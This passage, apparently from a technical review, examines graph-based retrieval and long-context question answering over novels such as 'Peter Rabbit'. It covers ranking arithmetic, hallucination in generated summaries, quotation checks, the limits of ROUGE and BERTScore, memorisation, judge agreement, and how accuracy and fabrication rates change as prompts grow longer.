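The same arithmetic suggests a problem with novels. A passage that mentions Peter and Benjamin once each gets 0.78, and any passage that mentions Peter gets at least 0.62. If Peter is on nearly every page, the passage about the pie may rank too low to be included in the prompt. Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on collections of roughly 6,000 to 12,000 passages about many different subjects, where a typical name probably appears in only a few of them.

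They have a partial remedy, which they call node specificity. Before the walk starts, the software divides each starting node's weight by the number of passages it appears in. If a question named Peter, who was in 20 passages, and Benjamin, who was in one, Benjamin would start with 20 times Peter's weight. This has no effect when the question contains only one name. HippoRAG 2, the successor system in *From RAG to Memory* (2025), keeps personalized PageRank and makes more use of the passages.

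### Do summaries add things that are not in the book?

Zhang and Marfurt kept large models out of their own index for fear of invented content. They call GraphRAG "weakly grounded" because language models produce its entities, relationships, descriptions and helpfulness scores with no verifiable link to the text. (They also list its communities, but an ordinary clustering algorithm produces those.) They single out recursive summaries as a significant risk. A model merging two summaries doesn't have the book's text, so if one summary contains an invented detail, the model has no basis for leaving it out.

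Ou and Lapata (2025) share this concern and tested a remedy in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They had Llama 3.1 models summarize 194 recent books and 151 sets of court documents, all longer than 100,000 tokens, by summarizing chunks and repeatedly merging the results. In some versions, they replaced the intermediate summaries with passages from the source. With the smaller model, two of these versions scored about 10 points higher on the books in an automatic measure of agreement with the source. This is evidence that summaries drift, though staying close to the original wording probably also raises the score. The best method overall kept the summaries and added source sentences next to them, and Ou and Lapata concluded that the summaries were important for covering the whole document.

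Neither result says how often a summary is wrong. For RAPTOR, Sarthi and colleagues did count. They took 150 summaries from 40 stories, checked them by hand, and found that 6 of them, or 4%, contained something the underlying text did not support. In the example they print, the summary describes a character named Ajor as Co-Tan's sister, which the text neither states nor implies. (Their own account of the error calls her "Jr. Ajor". The summary has a sentence ending in "Bowen J. Tyler, Jr." just before her name, and they seem to have read straight across the full stop.)

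Sarthi and colleagues regard the 4% error rate as a minor problem. They found that none of the six errors had spread to a higher summary, and they saw no effect on the answers. But six cases are too few to show that errors rarely spread, and with a sample of 150 the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8%. If ten of the 20 texts in a prompt are summaries, each with an independent 4% chance of an error, about one prompt in three will contain at least one error. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote these summaries, and current models may well do better.

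There seems to be no comparable count for GraphRAG's reports or LightRAG's descriptions. Edge and colleagues write that a comparison of fabrication rates would strengthen their analysis. Nishida, Munne and colleagues write in *Dissecting GraphRAG* (2026) that model-written community reports often left out important facts or added irrelevant or hallucinated content, but the paper gives no rate.

Nishida and colleagues also tried replacing the model with a fixed template that listed each community's entities, with definitions from an outside dictionary, and then its triples. This took a fraction of a second, compared with 46 minutes for the model, and the answers on their tests generally improved. A template can't invent a relationship, but it copies any wrong triples in the graph. The tests also favoured the template, because Nishida and colleagues generated the questions from the same kind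 of triples that it lists.

Defenders of summaries can reply that some questions have no answer in any one passage. Sarthi and colleagues asked how Cinderella finds a happy ending. Ordinary passage retrieval returned mostly scenes of her transformation and the ball, and GPT-4 replied that the text lacked the story's conclusion. RAPTOR retrieved summaries of the whole plot, and GPT-4 answered correctly. (It added that Cinderella and the Prince marry. The parts of the retrieved text that Sarthi and colleagues print don't mention a wedding, so this may have come from memory, although they had told the model to use only that text.)

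Edge and colleagues add that leaving out summaries is also risky. When asked for the themes of a collection, a system without them may present a few retrieved facts as if they were an overview. The answer could then be misleading even if every fact in it were traceable to a source.

This is a good argument for summaries of a large archive, but a weaker one for a single novel, which a current model can read whole. Edge and colleagues limited every prompt to 8,000 tokens, while their collections had more than a million. They also tested GraphRAG's last two stages without the graph or its reports, having the model write partial answers directly from the source text and then a final one. The answers were about as broad, but for one collection the model had to read 38 times as much text per question as with the top-level reports.

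A system can also use summaries only when a question needs them. Chen and colleagues' *PAGE-RAG* first classifies the question as local, relational (about connections) or global (about themes). It always retrieves passages from the source, and adds a node's neighbours or a path between nodes for relational questions and community summaries for global ones. A question about Peter's dinner would not need a summary, so an error in one could not affect the answer.

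### Checking quotations by machine

A system can keep details a model makes up out of a graph by having the model quote its evidence and then checking that the quotation appears in the book. *Beyond Linear Context* (Fu, 2026) does this with detective novels. The software cuts a novel into blocks of 1,500 characters. A language model copies out the parts that matter to the plot, and the software compares every copy with its block. If the selection for a block fails this check, the system keeps the whole block.

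The model then extracts entities and relations from the copied parts and must support each relation with a quotation. The software accepts a relation only if its quotation appears word for word in a specific passage. Merging two names for the same person also requires a supporting quotation. The system keeps the full novel alongside the graph and records where each copied part begins and ends, so a reader can trace an edge to the exact place in the book.

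When Fu rebuilt the graph for one novel, the software rejected 164 quotations and 91 relations. The finished graph must also pass three overall tests. These are fairly lenient, since a graph can pass even if the software rejected up to 55% of the proposed relations.

The word-for-word check takes little compute and needs no judgement, but it only establishes that the quotation exists. If a model gave the relation (Peter, ate, blackberries) and quoted "bread and milk and blackberries for supper" as evidence, the relation would pass because those words are in the book, even though it was Peter's sisters who had the blackberries. Requiring the whole sentence as evidence would at least show the sisters' names to the next checker.

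## How can anyone tell whether an answer came from the book?

Researchers usually score an answer by comparing it with the reference answer, which software can do for thousands of answers at almost no cost. The scores are useful, but a model can score high on an answer it remembered from training and low on one it read correctly in the text.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

In its usual form, exact match gives full marks if the answer and the reference are the same string, and nothing otherwise. Zhang and Marfurt use a looser version that gives full marks if the answer contains the reference, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. Even this is strict. In their example the reference is "his shoes and jacket", and a model that answers "his shoes and his jacket" gets nothing, because the second "his" breaks up the string. (They also report a score called sequence match, which accepts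 this answer.)

ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without other words in between. Precision (P) is the LCS as a share of the answer, recall (R) is the LCS as a share of the reference, and F1 combines the two:

P = LCS / words in the answer

R = LCS / words in the reference

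F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the shoes and jacket, the LCS is all four words of the reference, and the answer has five words. Precision is 0.8, recall is 1, and F1 is 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89, which seems fair.

The question about Peter's dinner turns out worse. Potter wrote "camomile", but the reference answer is "Chamomile tea". Here are the scores for some possible answers:

| Answer | Correct? | LCS | P | R | F1 |
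|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter has a dose of camomile tea that his mother made | yes | 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| The same sentence with "chamomile" | yes | 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Camomile tea | yes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Peppermint tea | no | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bread and milk and blackberries | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first answer is correct and complete and uses Potter's spelling, yet it scores less than a third as much as the answer that names the wrong kind of tea. Part of the reason is the missing "h", but the main reason is its length. Length may also affect published comparisons. On *Peter Rabbit*, GraphRAG scored 8 out of 100 in ROUGE-L and GroundedKG-RAG scored 34, with nearly equal BERTScores. Zhang and Marfurt read the gap as a difference in how well grounded the answers were, but length could explain it just as well. A 48-word answer that contained "chamomile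 tea" would score exactly 8, however well grounded it was.

BERTScore compares embeddings instead of spellings. A language model computes an embedding for each token in its context. For each token in the answer, the software finds the most similar token in the reference, then averages these similarities to get precision. Doing the same from the reference to the answer gives recall, and F1 combines them as before. Suppose "chamomile" has a similarity of 0.9 to "camomile" and 0.8 to "peppermint" (invented numbers). "Camomile tea" then scores 0.95 and "Peppermint tea" 0.90. The different spelling now lowers the score only slightly, but so does the wrong herb. Raw BERTScores also tend to be high even for unrelated texts, so researchers often rescale them, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

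Similarity to a reference answer can be a poor guide to whether a long answer is correct. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had two models independently write reference answers to questions about 14 classic books, and a third model grade them without knowing which model wrote which. Both sets averaged 91.4 out of 100. Yet when two references for the same question were both graded correct, their similarity to each other averaged only 0.20 in ROUGE-L and 0.15 in rescaled BERTScore. Answers from the paper's first retrieval system scored almost as high against the references, at 0.16 in ROUGE-L, even though a model judge found 17% of them to be about the wrong thing entirely. Comparing one embedding per answer was no better, since the system's answers were closer to the references (0.62) than the references were to each other (0.54). These answers were at least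 30 words long, and short factual answers leave less room for different wording.

A more basic limit is that these formulas measure overlap with a reference, not whether the book supports the answer, and one can change without the other. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ahmad and Khan in which removing the graph search left word-overlap accuracy intact but eliminated all traceable evidence. *RAGXplain* (2025) reports that after a round of improvements to several retrieval systems, answers kept more closely to the retrieved text on every dataset, but word overlap fell on two of them.

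### Questions written from summaries

Zhang and Marfurt took their questions and reference answers from NarrativeQA, probably the best-known set of questions about whole stories. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, collected 1,567 books and film scripts and matched each with a plot summary from Wikipedia. Paid annotators, who saw only the summaries, wrote 46,765 questions with answers. Using summaries was meant to produce questions about the plot, because people looking at a page of a novel tend to ask about a single sentence on it. The annotators had to use their own words, and the website stopped them from copying. A second annotator then answered each question, so each has two reference answers.

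As a result, only 30% of the answers appear word for word in the story. Exact match is therefore poorly suited to testing grounding, because a system that quotes the book precisely will fail it on most questions.

The summaries caused errors too. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) found that 8 of the 177 test books had a summary that did not match the text, so nobody could answer their 320 questions from the book. After removing these books, plays and texts that were not stories, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku look for mistakes in the remaining 4,223 questions and answers. It changed 38% of them. That figure overstates the problem because many changes only reworded something acceptable, but the originals included misspelled names, false assumptions and wrong answers.

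### Answers from memory

A closed-book control asks the same questions without the document to measure how often a model can match the reference answer from memory. In 2017, Kočiský and colleagues tested a model that saw only the question, although the concern then was that it might guess a likely kind of answer. Zhang and Marfurt gave gpt-5-nano the title and asked it to answer from its memory of the book. It matched 16% of the reference answers for *Peter Rabbit*, 17% for *The Phantom of the Opera* and 13% for *Robinson Crusoe*.

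With the whole of *Peter Rabbit* in its prompt, the same model exactly matched the reference answers on 13% of questions, about one question fewer than from memory. Its BERTScore rose from 49 to 59, so the story presumably helped, though exact match alone would not show it. All three books also come from NarrativeQA's training set, which makes it more likely that gpt-5-nano had seen the questions and answers.

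A closed-book score probably understates the role of memory, because a retrieved passage may remind the model of a scene it could not recall from the title. In *TRIAGE* (2026), when a graph search covered fewer than half of the things a question mentioned, the model still answered 77.1% of questions correctly, against 91.4% with full coverage. Anyone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the search was working tolerably well. *TRIAGE* attributes many of the correct answers at low coverage to the model's memory, and therefore scores the search separately.

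One remedy is to remove every question that models can answer without the text. But a newer model may have memorized more, so the filtering has to be repeated. Filtering also leaves the more obscure questions, on which models may score lower for reasons unrelated to memorization.

Another way to tell is to insert invented facts into the book. A researcher could add a sentence to *Peter Rabbit* in which his mother warms the bed with a hot brick, then ask what warmed it. No model could remember this detail from training. But a sentence by a different writer may stand out, and finding it requires little understanding of the plot.

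The third remedy is to alter a fact already in the book. If every "camomile" becomes "peppermint", a model that answers "peppermint tea" almost certainly got it from the text, while one that answers "camomile tea" must be relying on memory. Unlike a closed-book average, this gives evidence about the source of each individual answer.

### When the graph contradicts the model

Dell'Oro (2026), in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, ran such a test on graphs of general facts. The test has 1,462 questions, each with a graph that contains the answer. Dell'Oro replaced the answer wherever it occurred in the graph, altering it to four different degrees. For example, Dell'Oro shifted years by 3, 30 or 100, and used a language model to write slight, significant and comical variants of names and places. In the last version, Dell'Oro replaced the names with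 meaningless eight-character strings.

Two systems then answered the questions. In both, a small model proposes paths through the graph, and GPT-4.1-nano answers from these paths. Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR) can propose only paths that exist. Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) proposes a series of relations, for which software then looks up matching paths. An answer could follow the altered graph, repeat the original fact, or do neither:

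| Graph | GCR: followed graph | GCR: original fact | GCR: neither | RoG: followed graph | RoG: original fact | RoG: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | – | 13% | 80% | – | 20% |
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 26% | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 37% | 39% | 20% | 41% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 27% | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Meaningless | 24% | 21% | 55% | 7% | 35% | 58% |

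Both systems look good on the unaltered graph, but that graph often agrees with the model's memory, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 58% from the questions alone. When the graph was slightly altered, RoG's model gave the remembered fact about a fifth of the time, although the graph no longer contained it. An ordinary test would have counted these answers as successes for the graph.

With GPT-4.1-nano, 75 to 86% of the errors on altered graphs occurred even though the prompt contained a correct path to the new answer, so the search was not the main problem. The prompts also included an instruction to rely on the supplied information. When GPT-4.1-nano had learned the original fact and was given a correct path to a slightly altered one, it followed the path 72% of the time with GCR and 57% with RoG.

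A stronger model did not clearly help. Dell'Oro ran GPT-4.1 on 86 of the questions. With RoG, it gave the original fact in 30% of cases after a slight alteration and in 57% when the new answers were meaningless. It may have memorized more, since it scored 76% from the questions alone.

Word matching affected these figures too. Dell'Oro checked 100 answers that the software had marked wrong in the question-only test and found that 44 were valid. One gave the language of Jamaica as "Patois (Jamaican Creole)", but the reference list had "Jamaican Creole English Language". The models could therefore probably answer more from memory than the 58% and 76% indicate, and some of the "neither" answers may have been acceptable.

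GroundedKG-RAG gives its model sentences rather than paths, so ClashEval, an earlier test with altered text documents, is perhaps a closer comparison. In Dell'Oro's summary, GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a false one from a document 31.3% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 62.6% of the time. ClashEval counts this as a bias. Some of its questions were about drug dosages, where readers benefit if the model catches a tenfold misprint. But someone asking about the notice period in a contract wants the period the contract states, however unusual it is.

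### Checking an answer against the text

One direct way to test faithfulness is to split an answer into separate claims and check each against the source. "Peter's mother gave him camomile tea with honey" contains at least three claims: she gave him tea, the tea was camomile, and it had honey in it. The story supports the first two, so the answer scores two thirds, or fails if every claim must have support.

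The results depend heavily on the source used to check the claims. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) used two such methods: FActScore, which checked claims against a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, and SAFE, which checked them with Google searches. When GPT-4o answered with no supplied facts, 55% of its claims counted as supported under FActScore and 82% under SAFE. Both methods measure whether claims are true rather than whether they are faithful to the supplied graph. Sui and colleagues also tested deliberately corrupted graphs, where a model could score well by ignoring the graph, which Dell'Oro counted as a failure.

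The checker should compare an answer about a book with the book itself, not with the graph the system searches. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes what went wrong when a legal chatbot retrieved from the same documents that supplied the graph for checking its citations. The chatbot beat every independent system when the graph was sparse, but its lead over the weakest one shrank to 0.011 when the graph was denser.

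An answer can also be faithful to what the search found and still be wrong. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), answers based on a simple keyword search scored 0.97 to 0.99 for faithfulness but only 0.13 to 0.24 for correctness on 60 questions. A model will get such scores if it accurately reports irrelevant records or keeps saying it found nothing.

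Questions that the book cannot answer, like the one about what sweetened the tea, test for fabrication without a reference answer, though someone must first check that the book doesn't contain the answer. The test also needs questions the book does answer, because a system that always refused would otherwise get a perfect score.

Finally, a test can use quotations from the book. Sumit and colleagues list the chapters each of their questions depends on, with evidence from each, mostly quoted word for word, so they can check whether the search found the right places before looking at the answer. A test can also require the system to quote its own evidence. This makes the answer much easier to check, but it does not prove that the model took the answer from the book. The model may have remembered the camomile tea and then found a sentence to support it. To find out, a researcher would have to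 remove or change that sentence and ask again.

### How far do judges and annotators agree?

Most of these checks need someone to decide whether a text supports a claim or whether two answers mean the same thing. Researchers increasingly use a language model for this, but a model that ranks systems well can still be unreliable on individual answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, a Llama 3.3 judge's scores correlated above 0.95 with human judgements when comparing whole systems. For individual answers, the correlation for model judges was only about 0.6 to 0.8. System scores are averages, in which errors on single answers partly cancel out.

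On the same dataset, ROUGE-L also has a system-level correlation above 0.85 with human judgments for questions about text, but Bonomo and colleagues found that all word-overlap scores tracked human rankings poorly on stories. This may be because answers about a plot can be worded in more ways. The correlation also depends on which systems are compared, since almost any score can separate a very good system from a very bad one.

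A judge's instructions can change the result as much as its errors do. Sumit and colleagues told their judge to flag only answers that contradicted the reference or were about something else, and it found 83% of their first system's answers consistent with the references. Refusals did not count against the system, which said in 11% of its answers that the passages lacked the information.

Human annotators are not a fixed standard either. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

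κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Bonomo and colleagues reached that figure when two of them judged whether NarrativeQA's questions were acceptable, and 0.71 and 0.68 for the two sets of reference answers. (Their text gives an average of 0.83, which does not fit these numbers.)

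Scores on a scale vary more. Sumit and colleagues collected four scores from 1 to 10 for each of 191 answers, using a detailed rubric. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.22. The two most lenient annotators averaged 7.7, while a panel from a university English department averaged 4.7. For one answer, which explained the wrong event in *Persuasion*, the lenient pair gave 6.25 and 7.5, while the other annotator and the panel gave 1. Still, the four mostly ranked the answers in a similar order, and their average score was fairly reliable, at 0.77 on a measure that ignores how lenient each scorer is.

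Annotators also seem to forgive small errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied summaries that people had labelled "faithful" or "unfaithful". Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. Five language models judged the summaries sentence by sentence. The human labels were closer to the average of the sentence verdicts than to the strict rule for all five judges on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. Depending on the dataset, all five judges found an error in 2 to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five had flagged and agreed that 61 were unfaithful.

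The judges also made mistakes. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, on up to 29%. Under the strict rule, a judge that wrongly flags one supported sentence in ten, independently each time, will pass a fully faithful answer of three sentences 73% of the time, but one of eight sentences only 43% of the time. So if two systems are equally faithful, the one that writes shorter answers will appear better.

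## What happens to accuracy and fabrication as the prompt gets longer?

With all of *Robinson Crusoe* in its prompt, a model has the evidence for every question the book can answer, along with well over 100,000 tokens that are irrelevant to the one being asked. This extra text could make the answer worse in three ways. The evidence might be in a bad position, such as halfway through the book. Other passages might resemble the evidence and distract the model, as the sisters' supper in *Peter Rabbit* might when the question is about Peter's tea. Or the length alone might do harm, even if the extra pages were blank.

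These causes occur together in a real book, because a longer text has more material in the middle and more passages that resemble each other. They need different remedies, though. A developer can move important passages to the front of the prompt or remove passages that resemble them, but a problem with length itself calls for a shorter prompt or a better model.

### Evidence in the middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models often missed facts in the middle of a long prompt. This effect, known as "lost in the middle", was for a while a standard argument against full-context prompting but no longer applies to every model. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions very accurately wherever the fact was, even when the document nearly filled the context window.

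Google was testing its own model, but an outside test agrees. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted invented facts in Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a series of linked novels and stories that runs to about 2 million tokens. The models could not have learned these facts in training. For each of four models, the texts ranged from 10% to 100% of the longest prompt the model could take, with a paragraph of facts at one of ten depths. Each prompt had 30 questions, which asked for planted facts, for conclusions that followed from them, or for things the text did not contain. These are the results for the first two kinds, with a prompt that did not forbid the model to invent:

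| Model | Longest prompt (tokens) | Facts found, all lengths | Facts found, longest prompt | Correct inferences, all lengths | Correct inferences, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99% | 98.5% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99% | 93.6% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89% | 95.8% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68% | 58.5% | 48% |

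Gemini did almost perfectly with a million tokens, while Claude Haiku missed a third of the facts in a text about as long as *Crusoe*. Gemini and DeepSeek also found the facts at practically every depth. Claude Haiku's inferences fell to nearly 50% correct in the middle of the text and recovered towards the end, and GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. So some models released in late 2025 still got "lost in the middle", and the size of the context window didn't predict which ones.

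Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also filled each model's context window and scattered ten facts through the text in different patterns. GPT-5 mini answered all ten factual questions when most of the facts were near the two ends, and none when they clustered around the centre. They calculate that chance would produce such a difference about once in 100,000 tries, and they call it "distributional collapse", a separate problem from position. Neither claim is convincing. The calculation treats the ten answers as independent, although they all came from one prompt and could easily fail together. Position could also explain the result, because a model that overlooks the middle of its prompt would miss facts clustered there.

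The better evidence comes from Claude Haiku, which got at most 20% of the inferences right when most facts were near the ends, where their position should have helped. Combining facts that are far apart may well be a separate difficulty.

The shorter texts are software-generated summaries of the novels rather than cut versions, so the short and long prompts differ in style as well as length. This makes it harder to attribute differences in the results to length alone.

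### Adding nothing but length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The four kinds of problem were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short pieces of code. The evidence came first in the prompt, where models find it most easily.

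Before attributing the drop in accuracy to length, they tested whether the models could still find the evidence. In a separate prompt, they asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower. When it had to add three numbers, about 7,000 tokens of filler reduced its accuracy from 96% to below 40%.

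The filler in this test was essays by Paul Graham, which might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and the question is what x3 is if x3 = x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that x2 was 100, but three lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

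The small models generally did better with spaces than with essays, so distraction was part of the problem. But with 30,000 spaces, their accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task, and Llama's fell by 48% on the sums. Even with the evidence at the end of the prompt, right before the question, Llama's accuracy fell by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17%.

In the last version, the software masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it at all. They processed exactly the same words as in the short prompt, only with a large gap between the evidence and the question:

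| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000-token gap | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000-token gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

No single version isolates length. Masking leaves the distance between the evidence and the question, and moving the evidence next to the question leaves the spaces. Together, though, the versions make it hard to attribute the decline to distraction or distance alone. Du and colleagues connect it to position biases that models learn in training. If they are right, better training could reduce the harm from length.

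Results from the larger commercial models support this reading. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. GPT-4o lost 7 points in school mathematics and 1 in multiple choice, while Gemini gained 6 points in mathematics and lost 4 in multiple choice.

The exception is Claude, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% in multiple choice. The questions had four options, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. Claude must often have done something other than pick an option, perhaps declining to answer a prompt that consisted almost entirely of spaces. (The Claude results need care anyway. The paper's table names Claude 3.5 and its text Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rows for sums and for code are identical, so one is probably a copying error.)

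Du and colleagues tested a simple remedy for models that can find the evidence but not use it. The model first copied out the relevant text, then solved the problem in a new prompt containing only that text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added nearly 6 points without filler, so not all of the gain came from shortening the prompt.

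The same method was tested with GPT-4o on questions about collections of documents. On the harder of two sets, accuracy fell from 71.2% at 4,000 tokens to 63.2% at 128,000 without the method, and from 73.2% to 65.4% with it. The method raised accuracy by about two points at both lengths, but accuracy still fell almost as much as the prompt grew, presumably because the model had to find the evidence in the long prompt before copying it.

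Chroma, which makes a search database, also held the task constant while varying the input length. It tested 18 models, including leading commercial ones, and found that performance was uneven as the input grew. Chroma's customers use its product for retrieval, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Google's.

### Distractions of the model's own making

A model that reasons before it answers adds text to its own context, which can interfere with its recall of what it read earlier. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a long list of keys, each with a value, and asked for the value of one key. The question either named the key or gave a mathematics problem whose solution was the key. The models solved the mathematics about equally well at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, but they were much worse at then giving the value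 than when the question named the key.

The errors came largely from copying the value. Even when Whitecross and Rahimi inserted the correct key into the model's answer, along with the text leading up to the value, the model often made up the value. They suspect that the reasoning distracts the model because it is related to what the model has to find.

They then trained models to mark where they quote, and used software to restrict each quotation to words that occur in the prompt or in the model's earlier output. On long versions of the task, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 7.5% to 86.3%. This gain is less surprising because the training included the task, but the models also improved on other tests. As with Fu's quotation check on detective novels, the restriction guarantees that the quoted words exist, but the model can still quote the wrong ones.

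### Questions about things that do not exist

The experiments so far mostly measure how well a model uses facts in its prompt. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, also measured how often a model makes up facts that are not in the prompt. Roig filled a database with invented entities and facts, then turned it into documents using fixed templates. This avoided the risk of a language model adding details to the documents, and it let software score every answer against the database.

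Some questions were about an entity that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others about a detail missing from a particular document. Any specific answer to the first kind must be a fabrication. Roig put these questions, among many others, to 35 models with downloadable weights. All 35 took the test with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. Roig also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance there is in the model's choice of words, and ran each combination eight times. Here are fabrication rates for some of the models, each at whichever setting gave the lowest rate:

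| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of any model at any length, at 1.19%. The median rate was about 25% even at 32,000 tokens, and every model exceeded 10% at 200,000 tokens.

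That last result partly reflects which models were tested at 200,000 tokens. Roig left out models not built for that length, including the five with the lowest rates at 32,000. For a fairer comparison, the median rate among the 11 models tested at all three lengths was 23% at 32,000 tokens, 22% at 128,000 and 41% at 200,000. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, but for the typical model nearly all of the increase came after 128,000. GLM 4.6 went from performing well to making up answers to more than two thirds of these questions.

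Accuracy declined as well. Across all question types, the median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 points, with a range from 3.2 to 28.3 among the models that got worse. One model improved, but it scored under 30% at both lengths. Accuracy fell most on questions that required combining several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of these correctly at 32,000 tokens and 61% at 200,000, but it still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly at the longer length.

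Roig's longer prompts contained more documents, so they also contained more names and facts that a model could confuse with the ones in the question. The study therefore shows what happens when a collection grows, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of distracting content. This may not matter much in practice, because real archives also gain names and facts as they grow.

Long prompts also made some models repeat themselves endlessly. This was worst at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, so it can't break out of a loop. With 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its answers at temperature zero and 2% at temperature one. Developers often choose zero for factual work, and in Roig's tests it gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases, but higher temperatures were slightly more often better for limiting fabrication.

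### Finding facts and resisting fabrication

Models that are about equally good at finding facts in a document can differ widely in how often they fabricate answers when a fact isn't there. In Roig's tests, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91% and 90% of questions about a single document. But when the answer wasn't in the document, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3% of the time, and Llama did so 50% of the time.

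Finding an answer and resisting fabrication are different abilities. A model that always replies with the closest match it can find may get every answerable question right, but it will fabricate an answer to every unanswerable one. To avoid this, it has to recognize when the closest match doesn't answer the question and say so, even though a plausible guess would be just as easy to write. A test with only answerable questions doesn't measure this ability.

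Roig suspects that resisting fabrication depends on specific training, because fabrication rates differed more between model families than between sizes. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had rates of 40%, 50% and 27%. The largest did best, so size may help somewhat, but both versions of GLM 4.5 had rates under 4%.

The Balzac test gives another example. At a million tokens, where Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of the planted facts, it also made up answers to 14% of the questions about things the text did not contain. Here are the fabrication rates for all four models, again without an instruction not to invent:

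| Model | Fabrication, all lengths | Fabrication, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.3% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 27% |

Length made much less difference in Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's study than in Roig's. One possible reason is that they planted the same facts in every text, while Roig's longer prompts had more invented entities for a model to mix up. Their prompt also asked for the most logical inference when the story did not state the answer, which may have encouraged guessing at every length.

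More recent models can still get better at answering correctly while getting worse at avoiding wrong answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Those questions came without documents, but the same trade-off would apply to a model reading a contract.

### The strongest models of late 2026

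The laboratories now test long prompts with tasks that are harder than finding one planted sentence. In MRCR, the prompt is a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce a particular response, such as the fourth poem. This tests whether the model is distracted by the other seven poems, which closely resemble the right one. OpenAI reports results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports that model's results on Google's version of the test.

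Anthropic has used GraphWalks, in which the prompt lists the connections of a large network and the model has to follow them. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, quotes the scores from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8:

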